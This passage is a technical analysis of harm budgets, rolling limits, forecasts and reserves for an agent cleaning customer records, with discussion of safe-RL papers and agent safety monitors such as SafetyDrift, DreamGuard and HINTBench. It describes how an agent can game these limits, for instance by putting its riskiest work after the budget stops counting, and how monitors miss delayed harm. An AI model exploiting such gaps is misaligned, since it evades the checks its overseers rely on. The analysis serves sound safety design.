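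The right charge for a deletion depends on how many copies are left. The standard harm cost, as defined in the survey by Wachi and colleagues, depends only on the current state and action, so the state has to include the number of copies. Then each of the first nine deletions adds zero and the tenth adds 10,000, which gives the correct total. The company could also use another formulation from the survey, treating "no copies left" as an unsafe state and limiting how often the agent enters it.

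Every kind of limit can then block the tenth deletion. But by that point the company has only one copy left, and a disk failure could destroy it. To prevent this, the software can charge each deletion for the increase in expected total harm. Suppose each copy has an independent 10% chance of failing before the company can make new ones. With k copies, the chance of losing them all is 0.1ᵏ, so a deletion that leaves k copies costs

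10,000 × (0.1ᵏ − 0.1ᵏ⁺¹)

The deletion that leaves five copies costs 0.09 points, and each later one costs ten times as much as the one before. This table gives the number of copies left when each limit stops the agent:

| Limit | Each deletion scored separately | Scored by copies left | Charged for expected loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Per-action threshold of 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Episode budget of 200 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
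| Rolling limit of 20 in any 100 steps | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Aggregate accounting, cap of 200 | 0 (if judged after the run) | 1 | 2 |

When each action is charged for its expected loss, the per-action threshold is the strictest of the four limits. The threshold still doesn't directly account for earlier steps, but they now affect the charge that is compared with it.

A cruder method is to divide the loss equally, charging 1,000 points per copy. The total is right, but every limit in the table then blocks the first deletion, even though the nine remaining copies are plenty. The weakness of the expected-loss charge is that it assumes copies fail independently. If all ten are on the same server, they may be little safer than one copy.

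A reversibility rule needs no numerical limit on harm. Wachi and colleagues mention a 2012 proposal by Moldovan and Abbeel that the agent must always be able to return to its safe starting state. This rule allows the first nine deletions, because the agent can restore the missing copies from any that survives, but forbids the tenth, because no copy would be left to restore from.

### Faults that grow until somebody repairs them

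Now suppose that other software keeps copying the agent's bad merges into invoices and mailing lists, so the harm from each one grows by 0.5% a step until somebody repairs it. A fast step does 0.8 points of harm at first. If the agent takes it at step 1 of 1,000, the harm by the end is

0.8 × 1.005⁹⁹⁹ ≈ 117 points

A fast step at the end of the job still does only 0.8 points of harm. If the agent uses the fast method throughout, the software records 800 points, but the harm reaches about 23,300. Even with the slow method, the software records 100 points and the harm reaches about 2,900.

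Discounting makes this worse if the software counts growth in harm as it appears, because most of this harm comes late. With a discount factor of 0.99, the 117 points shrink to about 1.6.

Discounting works if the software counts each fault only once, at the step that caused it. A discount factor of 1/1.005 then gives earlier faults more weight, in exactly the right proportions. The cap has to be discounted too, from 200 points to about 1.4.

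It is simpler to keep the cap at 200 and weight each charge by the growth still to come. If g is the growth rate and T is the step at which growth stops, a step t that does c points of harm at first costs

c × (1 + g)^(T − t)

The charge is again the increase in expected total harm. A fast step at step 1 uses 117 of the 200 points, so the agent doesn't have enough left for a second one immediately afterwards. The charges are never negative, so the software can check them against the remaining budget as before.

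The next table compares the harm accumulated by step 1,000 with and without the growth weight. In the first column, the agent uses the best plans from the earlier sections, and the ranges depend on whether the fast steps come late or early.

| Limit | Harm if charges ignore growth | Harm if charges include growth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Per-action threshold of 1 | 23,300 | 216 |
| Episode budget of 200 | 3,060 to 13,300 | 200 |
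| Rolling limit of 20 in any 100 steps | 5,200 to 6,400 | At most 200 |
| Aggregate accounting, cap of 200 | 23,300 (if judged after the run) | 200 |

When charges ignore growth, the rolling limit has a better worst case than the episode budget because it stops the agent from taking all its fast steps at the start. When charges include growth, the threshold permits slow steps only in the last 462 steps and fast ones only in the last 45. A longer job would not raise the threshold's total of 216, because the threshold would block all the extra steps.

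The best plan under the weighted episode budget is to idle for about 722 steps, use the slow method for 139 and finish with 139 fast steps. This cleans about 1,530 records, roughly half as many as when harm doesn't grow. The budget's charges are also right only if T is when the faults are repaired. If nobody repairs them until 500 steps after the job ends, every charge should be about 12 times as large. Setting T to the end of the job would then encourage the agent to leave its riskiest work until just before the software stops counting harm.

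Regular repairs help much more than waiting. Suppose the company finds and fixes all faults after every 100 steps, which stops the harm from growing but doesn't undo past harm. A thousand slow steps then do 129 points of harm instead of 2,900. With the same 200-point budget, the agent can take 98 fast steps and 902 slow ones and clean 2,686 records.

### When is a rolling limit enough?

As with lockouts, a rolling limit is adequate only if the damage heals before it drops out of the count. Suppose a rule allows three deletions in any 100 steps, and the agent makes them at the start of each hundred:

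- If nobody makes new copies, the agent deletes the last one at step 301.
- If the company makes a new copy every 50 steps, the stock falls by one per hundred steps on balance, and the last copy is gone at step 703.
- If the company makes a new copy every 25 steps, up to a maximum of ten, the stock never falls below seven.

The rolling limit protects the archive only in the last case, where the company replaces copies at least as fast as the rule lets the agent delete them. Customers' trust may recover much more slowly. If a customer would leave after a third lockout within a year, a limit with a 100-step window stops counting the first two long before the customer has forgiven them.

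When faults grow, a running total that fades over time can stay accurate only if repair outpaces growth. Suppose a support team repairs 1% of the outstanding harm at each step and the rest grows by 0.5%. Each step then multiplies the outstanding harm by 0.99 × 1.005, or about 0.995, and a total that fades at that rate stays accurate. If the team repairs only 0.4% per step, the factor is about 1.001. The outstanding harm then grows even after the agent stops, and any total that fades will understate it.

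### Do agents' errors grow in practice?

Agents' early errors often persist. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes how an error such as a missing filter or a wrong ID can carry into an intermediate table that later steps reuse as if it were correct. In 71 of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues traced, the error first corrupted the agent's information about its task, such as a plan or a belief about what a web page showed.

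But an error can persist without growing exponentially. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, had 19 language models edit documents and then reverse the edits. In one task, a model splits an accounting ledger into a file for each type of expense, then merges the files again. A perfect editor would recover the original document. After ten round trips, three of the strongest models at the time had lost about 25% of the content on average. Each edit ran in a separate session, so errors could carry over only through the document.

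The rate of content loss fell over time, although Laban and colleagues describe the errors as compounding. GPT-5.4 lost 5.7% of the content in the first round trip. At that rate it would have kept 56% after ten, but it kept 71.5%. Larger documents lost more. Each extra 1,000 tokens increased GPT-5.4's loss by about 0.7 percentage points after one round trip and 3.6 after ten. This extra loss grew about fivefold over ten times as many round trips, so the extra loss per round trip did not increase.

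Growth-weighted charges would therefore overstate this kind of damage. About 80% of it came from a few round trips that each lost at least 10 percentage points, so a check on each edit might catch much of it. The results may have little bearing on the customer database, however, because the experiment included no other software that copied the errors.

### Learning the charge from labelled runs

If nobody can write down how harm depends on an agent's history, developers can try to train software to infer it from runs that people have labelled safe or unsafe. In *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024) use labels on segments of a run. They assume that each combination of state and action is safe or unsafe in itself, and their method classes a combination as unsafe if it occurs more often in unsafe segments than in safe ones.

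The backup example shows why this assumption matters. Suppose the state omits the number of copies, and people label whole runs as safe or unsafe. If half of the runs delete five copies and half delete ten, most deletions occur in unsafe runs, so the method forbids all deletions. If three-quarters of the runs stop at five, most deletions occur in safe runs, so the method permits all ten.

Adding the number of copies to the state removes the dangerous error. With the half-and-half data, the method permits the first five deletions and forbids the rest. The sixth to ninth are harmless, but the method forbids them because they occur only in runs that end badly. Chirra and colleagues prove that such false alarms are certain to disappear only if people label every step separately.

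*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints* (Low and Kumar, 2024) lets the cost depend on the whole history of a run. The cost is "non-Markovian", meaning that the current state and action aren't enough to determine it. A neural network processes the run one step at a time and updates a summary of what has happened so far. The agent uses this summary and the current state to choose its next action.

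They tested this on nine simulated control tasks, several of which had rolling limits that the agent had to learn from examples. One robot's average speed over the last 50 steps had to stay below a maximum. Some vehicles could spend at most 15% of the last 20 steps outside a safe zone. The network learned from about 400,000 script-labelled runs per task and classified 97% to 99% of runs correctly. The agent learned to meet the target of 90% safe runs. A version that couldn't use the summary did worse on three tasks.

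Learned labels can also supply the charges for an episode budget. Low, Gong and Kumar (2025), in *TraCeS*, train a network to estimate p̂ₜ, the probability that a run is still acceptable after step t. The charge for the step is

ĉₜ = −ln(p̂ₜ / p̂ₜ₋₁)

The network's estimate of this probability can never rise during a run, so no charge is negative. Over the whole run, the charges add up to −ln p̂. To make at least 90% of runs acceptable by the network's estimates, a training algorithm can cap the expected total charge at −ln 0.9, or about 0.105. This works with standard algorithms for constrained Markov decision processes.

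In the eight tasks of the paper's main comparison, a run was acceptable if its total cost was at most 25. TraCeS knew neither the costs nor the cap, but its agents' average costs ranged from 11.3 to 24.1. A simpler method that also lacked this information went over the cap on five of the eight tasks. TraCeS also needed fewer labelled runs, about 2,700 to 5,800 per task instead of 6,000 to 12,000. Its agents did lose some reward. On one running task, for example, the agent earned about 21% less than one trained with the true costs.

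These experiments don't test compounding harm, because the labels came from a simple sum of costs. The learned charges also tended to peak around the step where the total crossed the cap, even though earlier steps had contributed most of that total. In the backup example, a network that behaved this way would charge almost nothing for the first nine deletions and a large amount for the tenth, so the agent could again leave the company with a single copy.

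*SafetyDrift* represents accumulated risk with a hand-designed state, which is one of 60 combinations of data seen, tools used and reversibility. On 72 test runs, its monitor caught 94.7% of the violations and raised false alarms on 11.8% of the safe runs. A language model that judged each step separately caught 52.6% and raised false alarms on 38.2%. When the model also saw the last three actions, it caught 57.9% and raised false alarms on 47.1%, so the short history hardly helped.

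The monitor uses the type of task as well as the state, and its advantage may come from the type of task. In the full set of 357 runs, all 100 communication runs and 80 of the 100 data-handling runs ended in a violation, compared with 6 of the other 157. Flagging every communication and data-handling run at the start would have caught 97% of the violations, with false alarms on 12% of the safe runs. The labels also came mostly from the same hand-written rules that define the states.

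### What the extra accuracy costs

If the state also records the number of copies, from 0 to 10, there are 11 times as many states. The linear programme from the constrained Markov decision process would grow from three billion unknowns to 33 billion. Tracking each customer's trust adds far more states. If each of 10,000 customers can have had zero, one, two or three lockouts, there are 4¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ combinations. Software can easily store the counts, but a planner has to work with a summary, such as how many customers are one lockout away from leaving.

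The amount of data needed also depends on how detailed the state is. *SafetyDrift*'s prediction model has only five levels of risk, and about 200 runs were enough to estimate how agents move between them. Low and Kumar needed 400,000 runs to learn a more complicated dependence on history. Some runs also have to go wrong, or the software can't learn which states lead to harm. The company would have to produce those runs on a test system, because losing its real archive even once would be unacceptable.

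Finally, somebody has to know how the harm grows, and small errors in the estimated growth rate matter over a long job. The fast step that leads to 117 points of harm at 0.5% growth would lead to 43 at 0.4% and about 16,600 at 1%. No real harm grows exponentially forever, since the company has a limited number of customers, but it may be hard to tell in advance when growth will slow. More frequent repairs make the exact rate less important because the harm has less time to grow between them. Over 100 steps, growth of 0.4%, 0.5% and 1% multiplies the harm by about 1.5, 1.6 and 2.7, respectively.

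## What happens to each limit when harms appear only later?

Suppose the company learns of a lockout only when the customer complains, 300 steps after the step that caused it. Faults no longer grow, so each fast step does 0.8 points of harm. If the software subtracts only reported harm from the agent's balance, the balance stays at 200 for the first 300 steps, then falls by 0.8 a step and reaches zero at step 550. By then the agent has done 550 × 0.8 = 440 points of harm. The software has recorded 200 of them and records the other 240 while the agent idles.

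With a delay of D steps and h points of harm per step, the excess is

h × D = 0.8 × 300 = 240 points

A smaller budget doesn't reduce this excess. With a budget of 100 points, the agent stops at step 425 after doing 340 points of harm. If the delay is 750 steps or more, the original budget never stops the agent, and it does 800 points.

Customers take the same number of hours to complain however fast the agent works, so doubling its speed lengthens the delay to 600 steps. The agent then stops at step 850, after causing 680 points of harm.

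### Harm that nobody pays for

Harm from the last 300 steps appears after the job has ended. If the software closes the account at step 1,000, only the first 700 steps affect the balance, and an agent can learn to exploit this. In the first 700 steps, it uses the fast method 185 times and the slow method 515 times, then it uses the fast method for the last 300. It cleans 5,395 records and does 439.5 points of harm, but only 199.5 of those points are counted in its account.

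The software could instead count each complaint against the budget of whichever job is running when it arrives. Complaints about the earlier job would then use up the next job's whole budget by step 250, before anyone has seen any harm from the next job's own work. A better fix is to log which step made each merge and keep counting complaints against the original job's budget for 300 steps after the agent finishes. This assigns the harm to the right job, but too late to prevent it.

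A rolling limit works even less well if harm is dated by the step that caused it. A complaint about something the agent did 300 steps ago never counts toward a window that covers the last 100 steps, so the agent can use the fast method forever. A running total that fades by 1% a step is only slightly better. After 300 steps, 0.8 points have faded to 0.04, and the total levels off at about 4 points, far below the cap of 20.

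The software can instead date each harm by when it arrives. The agent then takes 325 fast steps before 20 points of harm have arrived, waits 376 steps for the window to clear, and starts again. It averages 0.37 points per step, nearly twice the intended rate, and causes 80 points of harm in some stretches of 100 steps.

### Charging a forecast

The company can charge each step when the agent takes it, using a forecast, and correct the charge when the complaints arrive. With accurate forecasts, the delay makes no difference. If the forecast for a fast step is f points and the true harm is h, an agent that uses only the fast method exceeds its budget by

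D × (h − f)

provided that the budget lasts until the first complaints arrive. With a forecast of 0.4, the agent stops at step 400 after 320 points, which is 120 too many. Halving the forecast error does as much good as halving the delay.

A planning agent may also choose the wrong mix of methods. This table assumes that the forecast for slow steps is right and that nobody corrects the one for fast steps:

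| Forecast for a fast step | Fast steps taken | Records cleaned | Real harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 | 333 | 4,331 | 333 |
| 0.8 (correct) | 142 | 2,994 | 199 |
| 1.6 | 66 | 2,462 | 146 |

Suppose the first complaints reveal the true figure and the software immediately revises all the earlier charges. An agent that started with the high forecast loses nothing, because it can take the missing fast steps later. An agent that started with the low forecast may learn this too late. By step 300, it has done 240 points of harm if it took its fast steps first, but only 100 if it spread them evenly, one step in three, in which case it can still finish with the best plan. Real complaints would reveal the figure more slowly, since most fast steps lock nobody out.

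The budget system of Pan and colleagues already charges an estimated amount before each tool call runs, so observing harm late doesn't affect its balance. Biased estimates do affect it, and Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their rules and language-model evaluators may introduce bias.

### Holding a reserve

A reserve can cover the worst case instead of the likely one. The software sets aside part of the budget when the agent acts, then releases whatever the harm did not use. An action may go ahead only if, counting its own reserve,

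harm from settled steps + reserves still held ≤ 200

If every reserve is at least as large as the harm that eventually appears, the left-hand side never falls below the real total, so the job stays within budget.

This guarantee can greatly reduce how much work the agent gets done. Suppose, as before, that one fast step in ten locks a customer out for eight hours and the rest do no harm. Each fast step then needs a reserve of 8 points, so 25 steps reserve the whole budget until the first results arrive. Over the whole job, the agent takes about 85 fast steps, cleans 765 records and does an average of 68 points of harm. It can't take slow steps while it waits if those can also cause an eight-hour lockout, because they need the same reserve.

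Setting the reserve too high slows the agent further. At 16 points per step, for example, the agent takes only about 44 fast steps. The job is no longer guaranteed to stay within budget if the reserve is too low. If some lockouts last 80 hours, three of them exceed the budget. But the company doesn't have to know how often lockouts happen. The original reserve would keep the job within budget even if one fast step in five caused an eight-hour lockout.

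If lockouts are independent, one shared reserve for all the fast steps can be much smaller than the total of separate reserves. The harm from f fast steps then has a mean of 0.8f and a standard deviation of about 2.4√f. If each slow step always does 0.1 points of harm and the agent plans for the mean plus two standard deviations, it can take 81 fast steps and 919 slow ones, which together clean 2,567 records. With this plan, the chance of exceeding the budget is a few per cent instead of zero.

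The software also has to decide when to release a reserve. Suppose complaints take 300 steps on average, and an outstanding complaint has the same chance of arriving at each step, however long ago the lockout happened. After 300 steps, 37% of complaints have still not arrived, so if there has been no complaint by then, that is weak evidence that a step was harmless. The expected harm from a fast step without a complaint falls from 0.8 points to 0.31 after 300 steps and 0.12 after 600, and a reserve based on expected harm should shrink with it.

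### Letting observation keep up

The company can also limit the rate of harm. If the agent does at most r points of harm per step, at most 300r points are unobserved at any moment. The software can then stop the agent when the observed harm reaches 200 − 300r. For the fast method this is below zero, so the agent can't use that method continuously. If the agent uses the fast method for one step in seven, r is 0.2 and the stopping point is 140. The agent reaches it at step 1,000, just as the job ends, so the precaution doesn't cut the job short.

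Pausing is much less efficient than mixing the methods. An agent that takes 25 fast steps and then waits 300 steps for complaints cleans only 900 records in the whole job, compared with 2,000 if it used the slow method alone.

Pacing still depends on a forecast of r. If each fast step actually causes 1.6 points of harm, the agent that mixes methods stops at about step 745, having caused 234 points. If the company wrongly sets r to 0.4, the agent stops at step 700, at 2,100 records, with 60 points of the budget unused.

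### Comparing the futures with and without an action

A forecast should leave out harm that would have happened anyway. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that research on side effects (changes to the surroundings that a task doesn't require) usually does this by comparing outcomes with a baseline in which the agent does nothing.

Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind developed an influential version in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*. Their method lowers the agent's reward when an action makes situations harder to reach than they would have been without it. R(x; s) measures how easily the agent can get from state x to state s. It is 1 if the agent is already there, 0 if it can never get there, and γᴺ if the trip takes N steps, where γ is a discount factor. For a current state x and a baseline state x′, the penalty is proportional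 to

d = (1/|S|) × Σ max{0, R(x′; s) − R(x; s)}

The sum runs over all |S| possible states. Breaking a vase raises d because the agent can no longer reach any state where the vase is whole.

The "stepwise" baseline compares the result of the agent's latest action with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing at that step. This comparison can miss delayed harm. Suppose the agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt and the vase falls off two steps later. Right after the action, the vase is intact, as it would be if the agent had done nothing, so the comparison finds no difference. By the time the vase breaks, doing nothing for one step would no longer save it, so the comparison again finds no difference.

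The method therefore simulates both futures, assuming that the agent does nothing from then on, and replaces each R with a weighted average over the future:

(1 − γ) × Σ γᵏ R(xₖ; s), for k = 0, 1, 2, …

where xₖ is the state k steps later. The penalty now falls on the step that put the vase on the belt. But permanent damage that appears D steps later has a weight of only γᴰ. With γ = 0.99, that is 0.98 after two steps and about 0.05 after 300, so a charge for late lockouts would nearly vanish.

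The researchers compared baselines in small grid worlds, with 20 training runs for each combination:

- In Sushi, a belt carries a dish to a hungry diner. Agents penalised for lost reachability since the start of the episode took the dish off the belt, because eating it is irreversible.
- In Vase, agents with a baseline of inaction since the start and discounted reachability did rescue a vase from the belt for a reward and then put it back.
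- In Box, the agent has to push a box aside without trapping it in a corner. A cruder penalty, which asks only whether the agent can return to the baseline state, failed with every baseline because both ways of pushing the box are irreversible.

Stepwise relative reachability avoided all three problems, but the agent had a perfect simulator of what happens when it does nothing. The exact method also compares every pair of states, which is feasible only in tiny worlds.

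The same team changed its mind about the stepwise baseline in 2020. In the earlier example of the door and the vase, the stepwise method charges the agent for the forecast breakage and never refunds the charge, even if the agent closes the door. With a reserve, the software would set the amount aside when the door opens and release it when the agent closes the door.

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* instead recommends running the baseline from the start of the episode. Its method rewards the agent for keeping possible future tasks achievable, but only if they would have been achievable had the agent done nothing. The exact version of the method caused no side effects in three test worlds and left the sushi alone. It ran out of memory in a larger puzzle with three boxes, where an approximation caused about one side effect per episode, compared with three for an agent without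 the extra reward.

Doing nothing can also be a dangerous baseline. In Lindner and colleagues' example, a car is on a highway, where inaction probably leads to a crash. The record-cleaning agent has the same problem with the 50 suspended accounts. A no-action forecast would count 400 points and block the suspension, although restoring the accounts promptly would keep the total to 10. Lindner and colleagues call for new assumptions about what the agent does in the simulated future. One option is to assume it takes the least harmful way out, which the budget check for safe stopping already calculates.

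The stepwise baseline is still used. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* adopted it in 2025 because it doesn't penalise inaction or penalise the same effect repeatedly.

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, replace reachability with scores from several overseers, which can be smaller language models or simple rules. The penalty adds up how far each overseer's score for an action differs from its score for a cautious default. After each action, the software observes a loss ℓ between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weight λ on the penalty:

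new λ = λ + η × (ℓ − α)

where α is the acceptable average loss and η the size of the adjustment. In tests on coding tasks and text-based games, violation rates closely matched the targets. The method assumes that the loss is visible straight after the action. If losses took 300 steps to appear, the software would record 300 zeros at the start and reduce λ by 300ηα, making the agent less cautious while unseen harm built up.

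### Early warning in language-model agents

*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a monitor that estimates risk before each tool call. A small neural network keeps a fixed-size summary of the run and predicts how the proposed action would change that summary. It uses this prediction to produce separate scores for immediate danger and for danger building up over the run. The monitor combines the immediate score with two averages of the build-up score, then allows, holds or blocks the action. Each check takes about 25 milliseconds.

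The build-up score is trained to predict hazards at most three steps ahead. Its target is 1 for a hazardous step and the step before it, about 0.51 two steps before the hazard, about 0.26 three steps before, and zero for any earlier step.

| Benchmark | Unsafe runs caught | False alarms on safe runs | Unsafe runs stopped before the first hazardous step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SafetyDrift | 96.3% | 3.7% | 96.3% |
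| ASSE-Security | 77.2% | 9.8% | 34.8% |
| Agent Security Bench | 74.2% | 13.6% | Not compared here |
| AgentDojo | 76.9% | 29.4% | Not compared here |

On *SafetyDrift*, the only one of the four benchmarks designed for risk that builds gradually, the monitor intervened an average of 3.63 steps before the first hazardous action. The training and calibration data came from the same benchmark, and judging by the percentages, the test set had only about 27 unsafe and 27 safe runs. Because the average lead was above three steps, some interventions came before the training labels would have shown any risk. The monitor may partly recognise the type of task, which predicts most violations in *SafetyDrift*.

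The build-up score seems to help elsewhere. Without it, false alarms on ASSE-Security rose from 9.8% to 24.9%, and early stops fell from 34.8% to 25.8%. In a live test with GPT-5.1 on 100 tasks, the monitor raised the safety rate on unsafe tasks from 18.75% to 72.92%, while success on harmless tasks fell from 94.23% to 90.38%. Lin and colleagues suggest recalibrating the monitor for each new setting.

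DreamGuard forecasts hazardous actions that have not happened yet, but in a delayed lockout the harmful action has already happened and looked routine. *HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, April 2026) comes closer to this case. It contains 596 runs, averaging 24 steps, in which nobody attacks the agent but its own errors may stay hidden and affect later decisions. In one run, the agent makes up a hotel's address after a lookup fails. Most runs are synthetic, with one to three errors inserted into each risky run, and the researchers kept only runs that three annotators all accepted.

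Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the best model at judging complete runs. Its scores imply that it flagged 350 of 400 risky synthetic runs and 33 of 136 safe ones, a false alarm rate of 24%. The researchers then cut off the risky runs immediately after the first risky action and mixed them with 400 partial safe runs. Claude flagged only 161 of the 400 risky runs, with 26 false alarms. GPT-5.5 did slightly better overall, catching 180 with 52 false alarms.

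When a model misses an error, a harm budget counts the action's forecast harm as zero. Even with the best of these models, over half of the risky actions would therefore add nothing to the total. Complete runs often contain further errors as well as the consequences of the first, which may explain part of the drop. The partial runs were also recordings, so the test doesn't show whether a live monitor could have prevented any harm.

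Correcting the account later requires finding the step that caused the harm, which is harder still. Claude's F1 score for locating risky steps was 59%, even though a guess within three steps counted as correct. People trained on the guidelines scored 90%. Newer models may do better, but an account that records harm at the step that caused it needs either accurate tracing or a log that links each harm to a tool call.

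### The four limits with a 300-step delay

Suppose the record-cleaning agent uses the fast method whenever its limit allows and idles otherwise. This table gives the real harm from 1,000 steps:

| Limit | Charged when harm appears | Accurate forecast | Forecast of half the true harm, never corrected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Per-action threshold of 1 | 800 | 800 | 800 |
| Episode budget of 200 | 440 | 200 | 400 |
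| Rolling limit of 20 in any 100 steps | 499 | 200 | 400 |
| Aggregate accounting, cap of 200 | 800 (if judged after the run) | 200 | 400 |

Total harm under the threshold stays the same because the fast method passes either way. But if the software counts only visible harm, the threshold loses its main strength, because an action that will lock out 150 customers looks harmless when the agent proposes it and so passes. Forecasting the harm restores this protection as long as the forecast is at least 1 point, even if that is far too low.

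The total under the rolling limit is 499 points if the software dates harm by when it appears, but 800 if it dates harm by when the agent caused it. A longer window helps only partly. With a cap of 80 points in any 400 steps, the agent stops at step 400 after causing 320 points of harm, which is again 240 points over the cap.

A harmful run can pass aggregate accounting if the total is checked too soon. An agent that takes 700 slow steps and then 300 fast ones does 310 points of harm, but only 70 are visible at step 1,000. The rest are visible by step 1,300. If the agent works on a copy of the database, waiting doesn't reveal the delayed harm, because no customer logs in to the copy, so the company still has to forecast it.
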